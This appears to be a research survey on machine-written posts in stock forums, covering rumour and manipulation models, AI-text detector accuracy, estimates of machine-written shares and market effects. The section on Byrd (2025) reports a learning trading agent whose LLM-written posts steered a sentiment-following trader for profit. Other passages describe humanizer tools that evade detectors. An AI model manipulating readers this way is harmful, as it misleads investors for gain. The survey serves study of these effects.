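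Discounting can also encourage promotion. If readers assume that every small company has a promoter and discount all praise, a company without one will look unpopular. Its shareholders then have a reason to start promoting it, just to offset the discount. Readers who misjudge the share of machine-written posts will discount too much or too little, and a manipulator benefits when they discount too little.

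Some readers may respond to an unreliable board by doing their own research. Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can never reflect all the information that is costly to collect. In their model, a trader can pay a cost c to learn part of what an asset will be worth. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so everyone else can learn something from the price for free. They can't learn everything, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

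If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no research, and paying for some would be worthwhile. The market therefore settles where informed and uninformed traders do equally well after the cost of research. At that point, the squared correlation between the price and what informed traders know is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the asset's value that research can reveal divided by the variance of the part nobody can know. If a × c is 0.05 and n is 1, the result is about 0.9. If c, the cost of research, doubles, the result falls to about 0.78.

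The formula does not include the amount of random noise. More noise hides informed trading better, which makes research more profitable, so more traders do it. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the proportion of informed traders also doubles, and the price is exactly as informative as before.

This result is partly reassuring about machine-written posts. If a flood of them leads some readers to trade at random, those trades make research more profitable, and the extra research can keep prices accurate. The extra research fully offsets the random trading only because Grossman and Stiglitz assume that traders are alike, that the cost of research stays the same, and that enough uninformed traders remain to become informed. If machine text makes good posts harder to find, research costs more and prices become less informative. Language models can also make research cheaper, for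 example by reading long company filings, which would make prices more informative.

The result is about prices. Traders who pay for research don't have to post what they learn, so a stock's price could stay accurate while its sentiment index became useless.

### When spreading a rumour pays

Some people know something valuable and have to decide whether to post about it and whether to tell the truth. *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) describes why they might lie. If other investors believe them, people who know that good news is coming can make more money by spreading a false bad rumour than by simply buying. They sell first, spread the rumour, buy back after the price falls, and wait for the good news. Investors who understand the trick will ignore the rumour, and then it contains no usable information.

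*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) offers one explanation of why people believe rumours. As Klumpp restates the result, readers may believe an opportunist if there is a real chance that the source is honest, or if the source posts repeatedly and wants to protect a reputation. Private information is also often wrong, so when a prediction fails, readers can't be sure whether the source lied or made an honest mistake. A manipulator can exploit that doubt repeatedly without readers ever being certain.

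This argument depends on reputations being hard to fake, and machine-written text makes them easier to fake. Suppose somebody runs 1,024 accounts. Each week, the owner uses half of the remaining accounts to predict that a stock will rise and half to predict that it will fall, then abandons those that were wrong. After ten weeks, one account has a perfect record. The same trick worked with letters, but a language model can give each account its own style and plausible reasons for every prediction. Platforms can make the trick harder by verifying identities and forbidding multiple accounts.

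A true rumour can also benefit its author. Van Bommel (2003), in *Rumors*, considers an informed investor with too little money to make full use of what they know. The investor buys, then spreads a true but vague tip. Followers buy, and because the tip is vague, they sometimes push the price too high. The investor knows when that has happened, so they can sell and profit a second time. The tips are informative on average, and both the investor and the followers gain at the expense of people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

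Brunnermeier (2004), in *Information Leakage and Market Efficiency*, found that a trader who hears a noisy version of an announcement before it becomes public can similarly profit twice, first by trading on the leak and again when the announcement is made. Such leaks make prices more informative in the short run but less informative in the long run, so a study of next-day returns could miss the later loss of information.

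A flood of random rumours can remove this profit. Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, adds a "noise rumormonger" to Van Bommel's setting, who spreads good and bad rumours at random. Followers can't tell the sources apart, and they do nothing if the rumours conflict. Let q be the probability that an informed person is present, and r the probability that a noise rumormonger is (Gelsomini allows r to differ depending on whether the informed person is present). If followers see only good rumours, the probability that an informed person is among the sources is

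ψ = q(1 − r/2) / [q(1 − r/2) + (1 − q)r]

The price moves by ψ times the average size of the news. Suppose the news is worth one dollar a share on average. If q is 50% and r is 20%, then ψ is 0.82 and the price moves by 82 cents. If q is 10% and r is 90%, the price moves by only about 6 cents. In that case, if trading costs 5 cents a share on both the purchase and the sale, the informed person can never profit from the rumour. Gelsomini found two other conditions under which spreading rumours is never profitable. In one, the possible values of the stock are all close together, so the price cannot overshoot by much. In the other, the stock is worth either a lot more or a lot less than its current price, so the rumour doesn't push the price past its true value.

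Random machine-written rumours would therefore make rumour-spreading less profitable. But the informed person in this model tells the truth, so these rumours also remove a reason to share real information. Gelsomini assumes that followers know how common noise is. Real followers who underestimate the noise would move the price further than 6 cents, and spreading rumours might become profitable again.

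Klumpp's own result is more optimistic about crowds. If enough traders have independent information and all report it, the price will then be close to the true value whatever any one of them says. Each trader then does best by trading on their own information and reporting it truthfully, which nudges the price in their favour. They can credibly say whether they expect a rise or a fall, but not how certain they are, because every buyer would like to sound certain.

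If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But Klumpp's argument requires every poster to be too small to matter. Somebody who controls half of the accounts on a board can move the price with their reports, so lying may become profitable again. Machine-written text costs so little that one person could run half the accounts on a small board, though the platform would also have to let that person open them.

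A source's time horizon also affects honesty. Schmidt's *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* presents a model in which investors who plan to sell soon have more reason to be truthful. Later news is likely to support a true rumour, which moves the price more before they sell. Investors who can wait have more reason to lie, because they can bet on the price correcting once the truth comes out. Schmidt found that newspaper rumours about takeovers were more likely to come true when the professional investors holding the company's shares traded more often.

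That seems to contradict the pump and dump, where the liar sells quickly. The difference is probably how soon other information arrives. Journalists and analysts will check a rumour about a large company within days, while a claim about a tiny company may go unchecked until the person who made it has sold.

### Cheap text and the quality of a platform

These models mostly take the number of liars as given. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) ask how many false articles or posts people will produce when text costs little to generate. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the work extends the 1980 argument to AI.

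In their model, producers earn money from readers' visits, and each can write true or false content. False content costs a fraction θ (theta) of what true content costs. A fraction ω (omega) of readers can recognise false content and ignore it, while the rest can't tell the difference. If both kinds of reader value information equally, producers write only true content when ω + θ is greater than 1. Otherwise the false share of new content is

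P = 1 − {[ω/(1 − ω)] × [θ/(1 − θ)]}²

The square comes from the value Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their illustrations for how quickly readers' interest falls as content grows. Suppose 80% of readers can recognise false content. If false content costs 20% as much as true content, nobody writes it. If the cost falls to 15%, half of new content is false, and if it falls to 10%, 80% is.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to lower θ. AI also makes true content cheaper to write, so θ falls only if the cost of false content falls by a larger proportion. They think AI could move ω in either direction, since it can help people disguise false content or help readers check it, but they consider disguise the more likely effect.

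A separate problem arises if readers get summaries from an AI service and stop visiting the original authors. With the values in the illustrations, raising the share of time readers spend with such services from 20% to 40% initially cuts the flow of new true content by a quarter. On a site that pays by views, such as Seeking Alpha, this could discourage people from writing the research articles that gave useful forecasts, even if nobody posted anything false.

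The model's exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. Producers have no reputation to lose, so a writer caught lying today earns just as much tomorrow. Readers who can't recognise false content never learn to do so. Allowing for reputation would probably reduce the share of false content, especially on platforms where authors have long histories. Platforms can also make false content more expensive to produce by having editors reject careless articles, and can help readers recognise it by adding labels. Hirshleifer and colleagues drew on this model to predict that the effects of AI would differ between Seeking Alpha, which has editors, and WallStreetBets, which doesn't review posts before publication.

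### A trading agent that also writes posts

The manipulator in the mixture model chooses the tone of the posts deliberately. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether trading software could learn the same strategy by trial and error. Byrd's simulated exchange replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight large companies, including Apple and Tesla, and a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

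Byrd used small versions of Llama, Meta's language model, to write more than 500,000 posts for the simulation's social media feed. Each prompt contained ten consecutive real orders and a request for an opinionated post about the stock, so the posts contained some information about recent trading.

One trader in the market followed this feed. About once a minute it received a random sample of recent posts, and a separate program labelled each as positive, neutral or negative. The trader then followed a fixed rule, buying or selling according to the label with the highest total score.

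The other trader used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. About every 30 seconds it chose how many shares to trade and a number from −1 to +1. A prompt turned that number into a mood, such as "extremely negative", and Llama wrote a post in that mood. The reward was the percentage change in the value of the trader's holdings. The software had no instructions to manipulate anyone and no information about what the number from −1 to +1 did.

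Byrd ran both traders first without letting the learning trader post, then with posting allowed. The table gives their average daily results across the nine symbols, calculated from Byrd's figures for each symbol.

| | Learning trader | Sentiment follower |
|---|---|---|
| No posts from the learning trader | $533 | −$17.30 |
| Posts in the follower's feed | $803 | −$19.75 |

Posting raised the learning trader's average profit by about 50%, with gains on seven of the nine symbols. The follower lost about 14% more. Byrd concluded that the learning trader had found how to use its posts to steer the follower's trades in its own favor.

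I would treat the 50% figure with caution.

Daily results varied widely, with standard deviations of more than $1,000 for most symbols. Each experiment had 180 trials, or 20 per symbol. If the trials were independent, the $270 improvement would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could plausibly produce it. This calculation is rough because both experiments used the same five days. A test over more days would be more convincing.

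The source of the extra profit is also unclear. The follower lost only about $2.50 a day more, less than 1% of what the learning trader gained. The rest must have come from trades with the replayed historical orders, perhaps because the follower's buying and selling moved prices in a useful direction. The replayed orders could not change in response to those price moves, as real traders' orders would have.

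Both results in the table come from the same hour of data that the learning trader had practised on. When Byrd tested the trader alone on a later half-hour of the same day, its average profit was about $20, compared with about $518 on the practice data. Byrd did not test the posting strategy on new data, where a manipulator in a real market would need it to work.

A market with one unchanging reader is also the easiest kind to manipulate. The follower couldn't notice that some posts regularly came before losses, and it had no other source of information. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns when to trust the feed, then measuring how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores the feed. That experiment would directly test how far readers' adjustments protect them.

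## How much text is machine-written, and how well detectors can tell

Few people label a post as machine-written, so researchers can't directly see how much of a sentiment index comes from machine-written posts or how much the tone of those posts varies. They use detectors, programs that judge from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Good detectors now make few mistakes on long articles but do worse on short posts. Most investor posts are short, so the published estimates leave out most of what goes into a sentiment index.

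### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then usually picking one of the likelier ones. People's word choices are less predictable, so statistical detectors run a text through a language model and check how probable each word was, given the words before it.

Probability alone is a poor guide, since a routine earnings summary is predictable whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore compares the text with altered versions in which the model picks other words for the same places. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used it on Reddit posts and comments. In simplified notation, its score is

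d = (L − E) / √V

L is the total log probability of the words in the text, and E and V are the average and variance of that total across the altered versions. A high d means the writer kept choosing words that were more likely than the model's typical choice, which is common in machine-written text.

Detectors work much better on longer texts. Suppose each of a writer's words scores 0.2 above the model's average choice on the log scale, and the model's choices have a standard deviation of 1. After n words, L − E is 0.2n and √V is √n, so d is 0.2√n, which is 1 after 25 words and 4 after 400. Chance alone typically moves d by about 1, so the same habit is hard to distinguish from chance in a 25-word post but easy to detect in a 400-word article.

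Binoculars, another statistical detector, uses two language models instead of one. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much that varies through the text.

Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on human and machine-written texts to tell the two apart. Pangram and Originality.ai are commercial examples. Pangram's developers repeatedly retrain it on human texts that are easy to mistake for machine-written ones, to reduce false alarms. A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on its training texts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, chose Fast-DetectGPT for Reddit partly because classifiers trained on news or essays do worse on conversation.

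EditLens, a free classifier from Pangram and other researchers, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. It assigns probabilities to four classes, numbered from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). The score is the probability-weighted average of the class numbers, divided by 3. A post with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for classes 0 to 3 scores (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2)/3, or 0.67.

With any method, the user has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising it lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, but raises the false negative rate, the share of machine-written texts that it misses.

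### How often detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, novel extracts, résumés and customer reviews. For each passage, they also tested a counterpart written by each of four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the share of machine-written passages that three commercial detectors missed, with each range running from the lowest miss rate among the four models to the highest.

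| Machine-written text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel extracts, about 1,000 words | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| News articles, about 450 words | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13.4% | gave no score for some |
| Amazon reviews after StealthGPT | 2.5–5.0% | 64–68% | 4–9% |

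StealthGPT is a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human-written. It evaded GPTZero most of the time but had little effect on Pangram's results.

False positives were also more common in short texts, reaching 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero below 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged no novel extracts and at most 0.75% of the human-written passages in any other genre. GPTZero and Originality.ai had their highest rates on reviews, a little over 2% each. The fourth detector, a free one trained on text from the much older model GPT-2, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human-written passages, depending on the genre.

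These error rates are probably somewhat too low. For the main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A researcher with a million unlabelled posts can't tune a detector this way. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of text from Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 2%.

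In 2026 Epoch AI ran a similar test with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using passages of roughly 500 words in the style of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. When the prompt was a simple request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models were given five passages by a real author and told to write something new in the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch and imitations of fiction the easiest. For blogs, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%.

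The imitation test is closer to what a careful manipulator would do, since anyone can paste a few real posts from a stock's message board into a prompt and ask for more in the same style. Board posts are also much shorter than 500 words, so detectors would probably miss a larger share of the posts in such a campaign.

On human writing, Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes in Epoch AI's 495 passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Even with no errors in a sample that size, the true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%. Accuracy also varies widely between detectors. In The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, other detectors failed on every text. False positive rates also differ between writers. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research showing that detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language, a group that includes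 many retail investors.

### From flagged posts to a machine share

Even a small false positive rate matters when few of the posts are machine-written. Let φ be the true machine share, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The share of posts that the detector flags is then

flagged = φ(1 − FNR) + (1 − φ)FPR

Suppose 2% of posts are machine-written, and the detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. It flags 1.90% of all posts correctly and 0.98% by mistake, or 2.88% in total. About a third of the flagged posts are human-written. The table repeats the calculation for other machine shares.

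| True machine share | Share of posts flagged | Human posts among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.47% | 68% |
| 2% | 2.88% | 34% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9% |
| 40% | 38.6% | 2% |

Solving the equation for φ gives a correction:

φ = (flagged − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.94, or 2%. The correction gives the share of machine-written posts without identifying them, so it helps estimate how diluted an index is but can't be used to remove those posts. Deleting every flagged post would also remove human opinions, which would be a large part of the deleted posts on a board with little machine text.

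The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on how accurate the error rates are. If the researcher in this example believed that the false positive rate was 2%, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.9%. A mistake in the false negative rate matters more when the machine share is larger. If a detector flags 40% of posts, the corrected share is 41% with a false negative rate of 5% and 49% with a rate of 20%.

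For a single stock, detectors can track daily changes in the machine-written share of posts only if the changes are large. With 132 posts a day, the StockTwits average in Cookson and colleagues' sample, a true share of 2% gives a daily estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true share is 30%, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a jump from 20% to 60%.

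Text from before ChatGPT can be used to measure a detector's false positive rate, since hardly any of it can be machine-written. For *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran the detector EditLens on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 and on 109,355 older ones from 2012 to early 2022. EditLens classed 23.16% of the recent posts as AI-generated, but also 6.56% of the old ones. With 6.56% as the false positive rate, the corrected share for the recent posts is about 18% if the detector misses no machine-written posts and 26% if it misses 30% of them.

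The two middle classes, for text that AI has edited, are much less reliable. About half of the old LinkedIn posts fell into them, although almost none of their authors could have used a language model. The correction also assumes that people still write as they did before 2022. If they have picked up phrases from chatbots, the false positive rate has risen and the corrected share is too high.

### Estimates for the web, news and social media

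The most careful estimate covers the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They used early pages to estimate false positives and labelled test texts to estimate false negatives, and let the error rates vary with factors such as language. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points before 2025.

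A Pew Research Center study found a much lower share. According to Fortune (2026), 10% of 10,000 pages that Pew collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with about 2% five years earlier. The earlier pages predate ChatGPT, so most of that 2% is probably false positives. Pew's figure is probably lower partly because Visokay and colleagues also count human text that AI has edited.

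A news index based on a few large publications is likely to contain less machine-written text than one that draws on every available source. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites, a group that includes the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages from the least linked ones. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

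Estimates for social media vary more. La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 popular subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9 million, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more. The highest monthly share in any subreddit was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. In r/politics, the monthly share never exceeded 1.28%.

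Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so La Cava and colleagues regard their numbers as conservative. But false positives may have inflated some of them. In r/teenagers, Fast-DetectGPT flagged some comments from before ChatGPT's release, and many of these were repetitive and had no punctuation. People or simple spam software could have written them.

Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the need for a threshold by comparing average scores. They compared Reddit forums where people ask for practical information, such as r/personalfinance and r/techsupport, with hobby forums. None of these forums is about stocks. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the average Fast-DetectGPT score of posts in the information forums rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby forums. Test posts that GPT-4o wrote for the study scored 2.48 points above human ones. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives an estimate that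 the share of machine-written posts rose 2.1 percentage points more in the information forums than in the hobby forums. The estimate is 3.4 points if the test posts are written by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model that is harder to detect.

The study found no relative rise in machine-written comments. Binoculars, the more reliable detector for comments, gave an estimated difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2). But the method measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would also find no difference if machine-written comments had become equally common in both. It therefore can't show what share of Reddit comments are machine-written.

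In July 2026, Pangram published a direct estimate of the share of machine-written posts on several platforms. It analysed about a million posts that its browser extension scanned as people scrolled, from users who agreed to share their results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the share was 10.0% on X and 4.4% on Reddit. Reddit replies were 98.1% human, but 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion were machine-written. The Decoder gives the shares by length for April to June 2026.

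| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector may read different posts from everyone else, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject. But its detector did well in both independent audits, so the large differences between platforms are probably real. One platform's share of machine-written posts is therefore a poor guide to another's. Studies of Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets estimate the shares on those sites and provide evidence on the market effects.

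### Posts too short to score

All of these social media estimates leave out short posts. Pangram and Wu and colleagues excluded anything under 50 words, and Ibrahim and Zaki anything under 200 characters. La Cava and colleagues set a minimum of 250 tokens, which removed three quarters of the comments they had collected. They consider detection on platforms with much shorter posts, such as X, an unsolved research problem.

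This is the main gap in the evidence for investor sentiment. Ordinary X accounts are limited to 280 characters per post, or roughly 50 words, so a 50-word minimum excludes nearly everything they write. Many StockTwits messages are little more than a ticker and a catchphrase, so a detector has hardly any text to examine.

The share of long posts that are machine-written is a poor guide to the share of short ones. Suppose a detector can score only the long posts, which make up a quarter of a board, and 8% of those are machine-written. The share for the whole board is 2% if people wrote all of the short posts and 77% if software wrote all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the data from long posts don't rule out any share in between.

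Pangram's data suggest that the true figure is nearer the low end, since the machine share was lower for shorter posts on four of the five platforms. People also have little reason to ask a chatbot for a five-word comment. But somebody who wants to flood a stock's board does have a reason to generate short posts, because regular users expect them there and detectors have the most trouble catching them.

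Averaging over many short posts doesn't solve the problem either. Ibrahim and Zaki's test comments met the 200-character minimum, yet only those from GPT-4o scored well above human comments on Fast-DetectGPT, by 1.15 points. The gap was 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.20 for GLM-5.2. A rise of 0.05 in the average score could therefore mean 4 percentage points more machine-written comments if people use GPT-4o, or 25 points more if they use GLM-5.2. The average score of human writing can easily drift by that much, since the average for posts in the hobby forums fell by 0.155 between the two periods.

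Looking at the account instead of the post is more promising, because posting times and copied messages can reveal automation even when the wording can't. But this method would miss a person who pastes in a chatbot's text by hand.

### The tone of machine-written posts

Research on the tone of machine-written posts has mostly measured averages, and on subjects other than stocks.

La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written Reddit comments expressed more admiration and appreciation than human ones in most types of community, and contained less conflict in debate forums. This fits the polite manner of commercial chatbots. Such comments might make a stock board look friendlier and understate how much investors disagree, which would matter because disagreement helped to forecast trading volume.

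*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts with others among 82,076 posts on X that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes. Of the posts with AI-generated content, 60.56% were negative and 12.37% positive, compared with 72.25% and 10.07% of the others. The AI-generated posts were therefore about 0.14 more positive on average on a scale from −1 to +1, so a machine share of 10% would raise the average tone by only 0.014. Most of the AI-generated posts contained images or videos, which counted towards their tone, so these results may not hold for plain text.

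Evidence from LinkedIn weakly suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that those with a higher AI score were slightly less positive. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest corresponds to a drop in tone of only about 4% of a standard deviation. Errors in the detector would make any real difference look smaller, but the result does not suggest that AI help makes people much more enthusiastic.

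None of these averages measures how much the tone of machine-written posts varies from day to day, which determines how much noise the posts add to an index. The variation could be large, because La Cava and colleagues traced all the machine-written comments they detected to about 2% of active users. If a stock board is similar, the tone of its machine-written posts on any day depends on a few people's prompts, and their quirks may not average out.

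Machine-written posts may also carry extra weight in an index that counts likes or replies. Wu and colleagues found that an author's more AI-assisted posts got slightly more reactions and comments than the author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues compared the vote scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. The difference was statistically reliable in 26, and machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those.

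## Market studies of machine-written investment posts

A detector can estimate how much of a forum's longer text comes from language models, but to learn whether that text is useful to investors, researchers have to compare the flagged posts with what the stock did afterwards. Two research groups have done this for Seeking Alpha, and one of them also covered WallStreetBets. Machine-written text on Seeking Alpha, which has editors, preceded better-informed trading, while machine-written text on WallStreetBets, which has none, preceded speculation. Both findings are based on a few thousand machine-written texts, and some of the estimates are weaker than the headline results suggest.

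### Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets

Hirshleifer and colleagues collected texts from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2024. From Seeking Alpha they kept the 57,581 of 83,654 articles that had one main company. From WallStreetBets they kept 64,848 of 969,747 posts and comments, so their results for that forum describe about 7% of its messages. Most of the excluded messages were too short for GPTZero, the detector they used, and some did not refer to exactly one stock.

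GPTZero gave each text a probability of being at least partly machine-written. The machine share on Seeking Alpha rose from almost zero in November 2022 to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell to about 3% by the end of 2024, after the site banned AI writing. On WallStreetBets it stayed under 2% until mid-2023 and reached 7.1% in December 2024. The low initial shares on both sites suggest that GPTZero rarely flagged human investment writing. This is better evidence than its 98% accuracy in the researchers' own test, because about 90% of the test texts were machine-written and a program that flagged everything would have scored about 90%.

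Seeking Alpha authors used AI more for companies with little news and few analysts. On WallStreetBets, neither news nor analyst coverage seemed to matter. If retail investors had been buying a stock unusually heavily over the previous three days, the AI probability of a WallStreetBets message about it was 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points higher, against an average of 3.6%. Among posts that start a discussion, the increase was 13 to 18 points.

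The table gives the main market results. Except in the odds row, "points" are percentage points of return and "SD" means standard deviations. An asterisk marks estimates at least two standard errors from zero.

| Over the next five trading days | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return per SD of positive tone, machine-written compared with human | +0.35 points* | −0.18 points |
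| Extra return per SD of retail net buying, on days with machine-written text | +0.43 points* | +0.33 points |
| Abnormal trading volume | −0.02 SD | +0.09 SD* |
| Volatility | −0.02 SD | +0.07 SD |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −0.02 SD* | no change |
| Odds of a lottery-like jump | −29% | +44%* |

The return result is easy to misread. Hirshleifer and colleagues fitted this equation, along with controls for the article, the company and the day:

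return = a + b₁(AI × tone) + b₂AI + b₃tone + error

AI runs from 0 for a human-written article to 1 for a machine-written one, and tone is in standard deviations. The estimates for Seeking Alpha are b₁ = 0.350, b₂ = −0.327 and b₃ = −0.149. When an article's tone was one standard deviation more positive, the stock's return over the next five days was 0.15 percentage points lower if the article was human-written and 0.20 points higher (0.350 − 0.149) if it was machine-written. The difference between these two slopes is 0.35 points, or 35 basis points, which is not the return an investor would have earned by buying after a bullish machine-written article.

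The b₂ term means that returns were 0.33 points lower after a machine-written article of average tone than after a human-written one of the same tone, although the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. The three coefficients add up to −0.13, so returns were slightly lower after a fairly bullish machine-written article than after a human-written article of average tone.

The evidence that the two slopes differ is also stronger than the evidence that machine-written tone predicts returns by itself. The difference of 0.35 is 2.1 standard errors from zero. The published standard errors imply that the slope for machine-written tone, 0.20, is at most about 1.7 standard errors from zero.

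Hirshleifer and colleagues found no significant reversal over the following five trading days, which by Tetlock's test suggests that the gain came from information rather than buying pressure. But the estimate for those days was −0.12, so as much as a third of the gain may have faded within two weeks.

The negative slope on tone for human-written articles is at least as important for sentiment indexes. In data from 2005 to 2012, negative words on Seeking Alpha were followed by lower returns. Ten years later, positive tone was followed by slightly lower returns, even when Hirshleifer and colleagues left the AI variables out of the equation. They link this to the general decline of social media signals after the GameStop squeeze. By their estimates, the overall slope would be zero at a machine share of 0.149/0.350, or 43%, while the average AI probability was 10.65%. If anything, machine-written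 articles slightly offset the misleading tone of the human ones.

The data on retail trading don't establish that machine-written text affects it differently on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets. On days with at least one machine-written Seeking Alpha article about a stock, heavier net buying by retail investors was followed by higher returns than on other days. Human-written articles made almost no difference. Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that machine-written text makes retail trading better informed on Seeking Alpha but not on WallStreetBets. However, the two estimates, 0.43 and 0.33 points, are close. The WallStreetBets estimate is less certain partly because it comes from roughly 1,200 combinations of stock and day with machine-written posts, compared with about 3,900 for Seeking Alpha.

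The narrower gap between buying and selling prices is a firmer result, nearly six standard errors from zero. The gap was about 5% narrower than average after days with machine-written articles, and the decrease after human-written articles was half as large. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do, so a narrower one suggests that less information is private.

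On WallStreetBets, machine-written posts came before heavier trading, larger price swings and more lottery-like jumps. Hirshleifer and colleagues define such a jump as a stock's best day in about a month, with a gain in the top tenth of gains across all stocks. Human-written posts had no reliable relationship with these jumps.

It isn't clear that the posts contributed to any of this. Machine-written posts tended to follow a surge of retail buying, and a surge can lead to more trading and larger price swings regardless of who writes about it. The regressions control for the stock's return and volatility over the previous month, for news and for earnings announcements, but not for retail buying in the days just before the post. A forecaster could still use the posts as a warning of volatility without knowing the cause.

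Machine-written posts also seem to affect the human text around them. Hirshleifer and colleagues compared WallStreetBets messages by the same author and found that the link between a message's tone and the tone of its replies was about three times as strong for machine-written messages as for human ones. They found no such difference on Seeking Alpha, but commenters there disagreed about 10% less under machine-written articles. A detector would correctly label the replies as human, so the share of machine-written posts on a board can understate how much of the board's tone began with a language model.

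In their February 2026 version, Hirshleifer and colleagues reach the same conclusions and add that AI-assisted writing leaned toward analysis and credibility on Seeking Alpha and toward emotion on WallStreetBets.

### What the Seeking Alpha ban can identify

Authors choose when to use AI, which weakens all the comparisons so far. On Seeking Alpha, they used it most for obscure companies, which have slower price reactions and fewer readers however the posts are written. Researchers can control for company size or news coverage, but not for everything that leads an author to use AI on a particular day.

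Seeking Alpha began treating AI writing as plagiarism and enforced a rule against it in 2023. The rule applied to articles about every stock at once, for a reason unrelated to any one company's prospects. Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou used it to study about 76,000 articles, in work that the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises. Using GPTZero and Originality.ai, they found that the machine-written share rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5%, close to Hirshleifer and colleagues' figure.

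The usual way to analyse such an event is to compare changes in two groups:

effect = (change among authors who used AI) − (change among authors who did not)

Suppose former AI users go from 12 articles a quarter to 9 after a ban, while other authors go from 9 to 8. The other authors' output fell by one article even though they hadn't used AI, so the ban accounts for about two of the three articles that the former users lost. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without a ban. This assumption could be wrong here if authors who had just been writing unusually fast were about to slow down anyway.

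Bradshaw and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and that this trend reversed sharply once the site restricted AI. The reversal suggests that AI use increased output. If prolific authors had simply been more likely to adopt AI, their output should not have fallen after the restriction.

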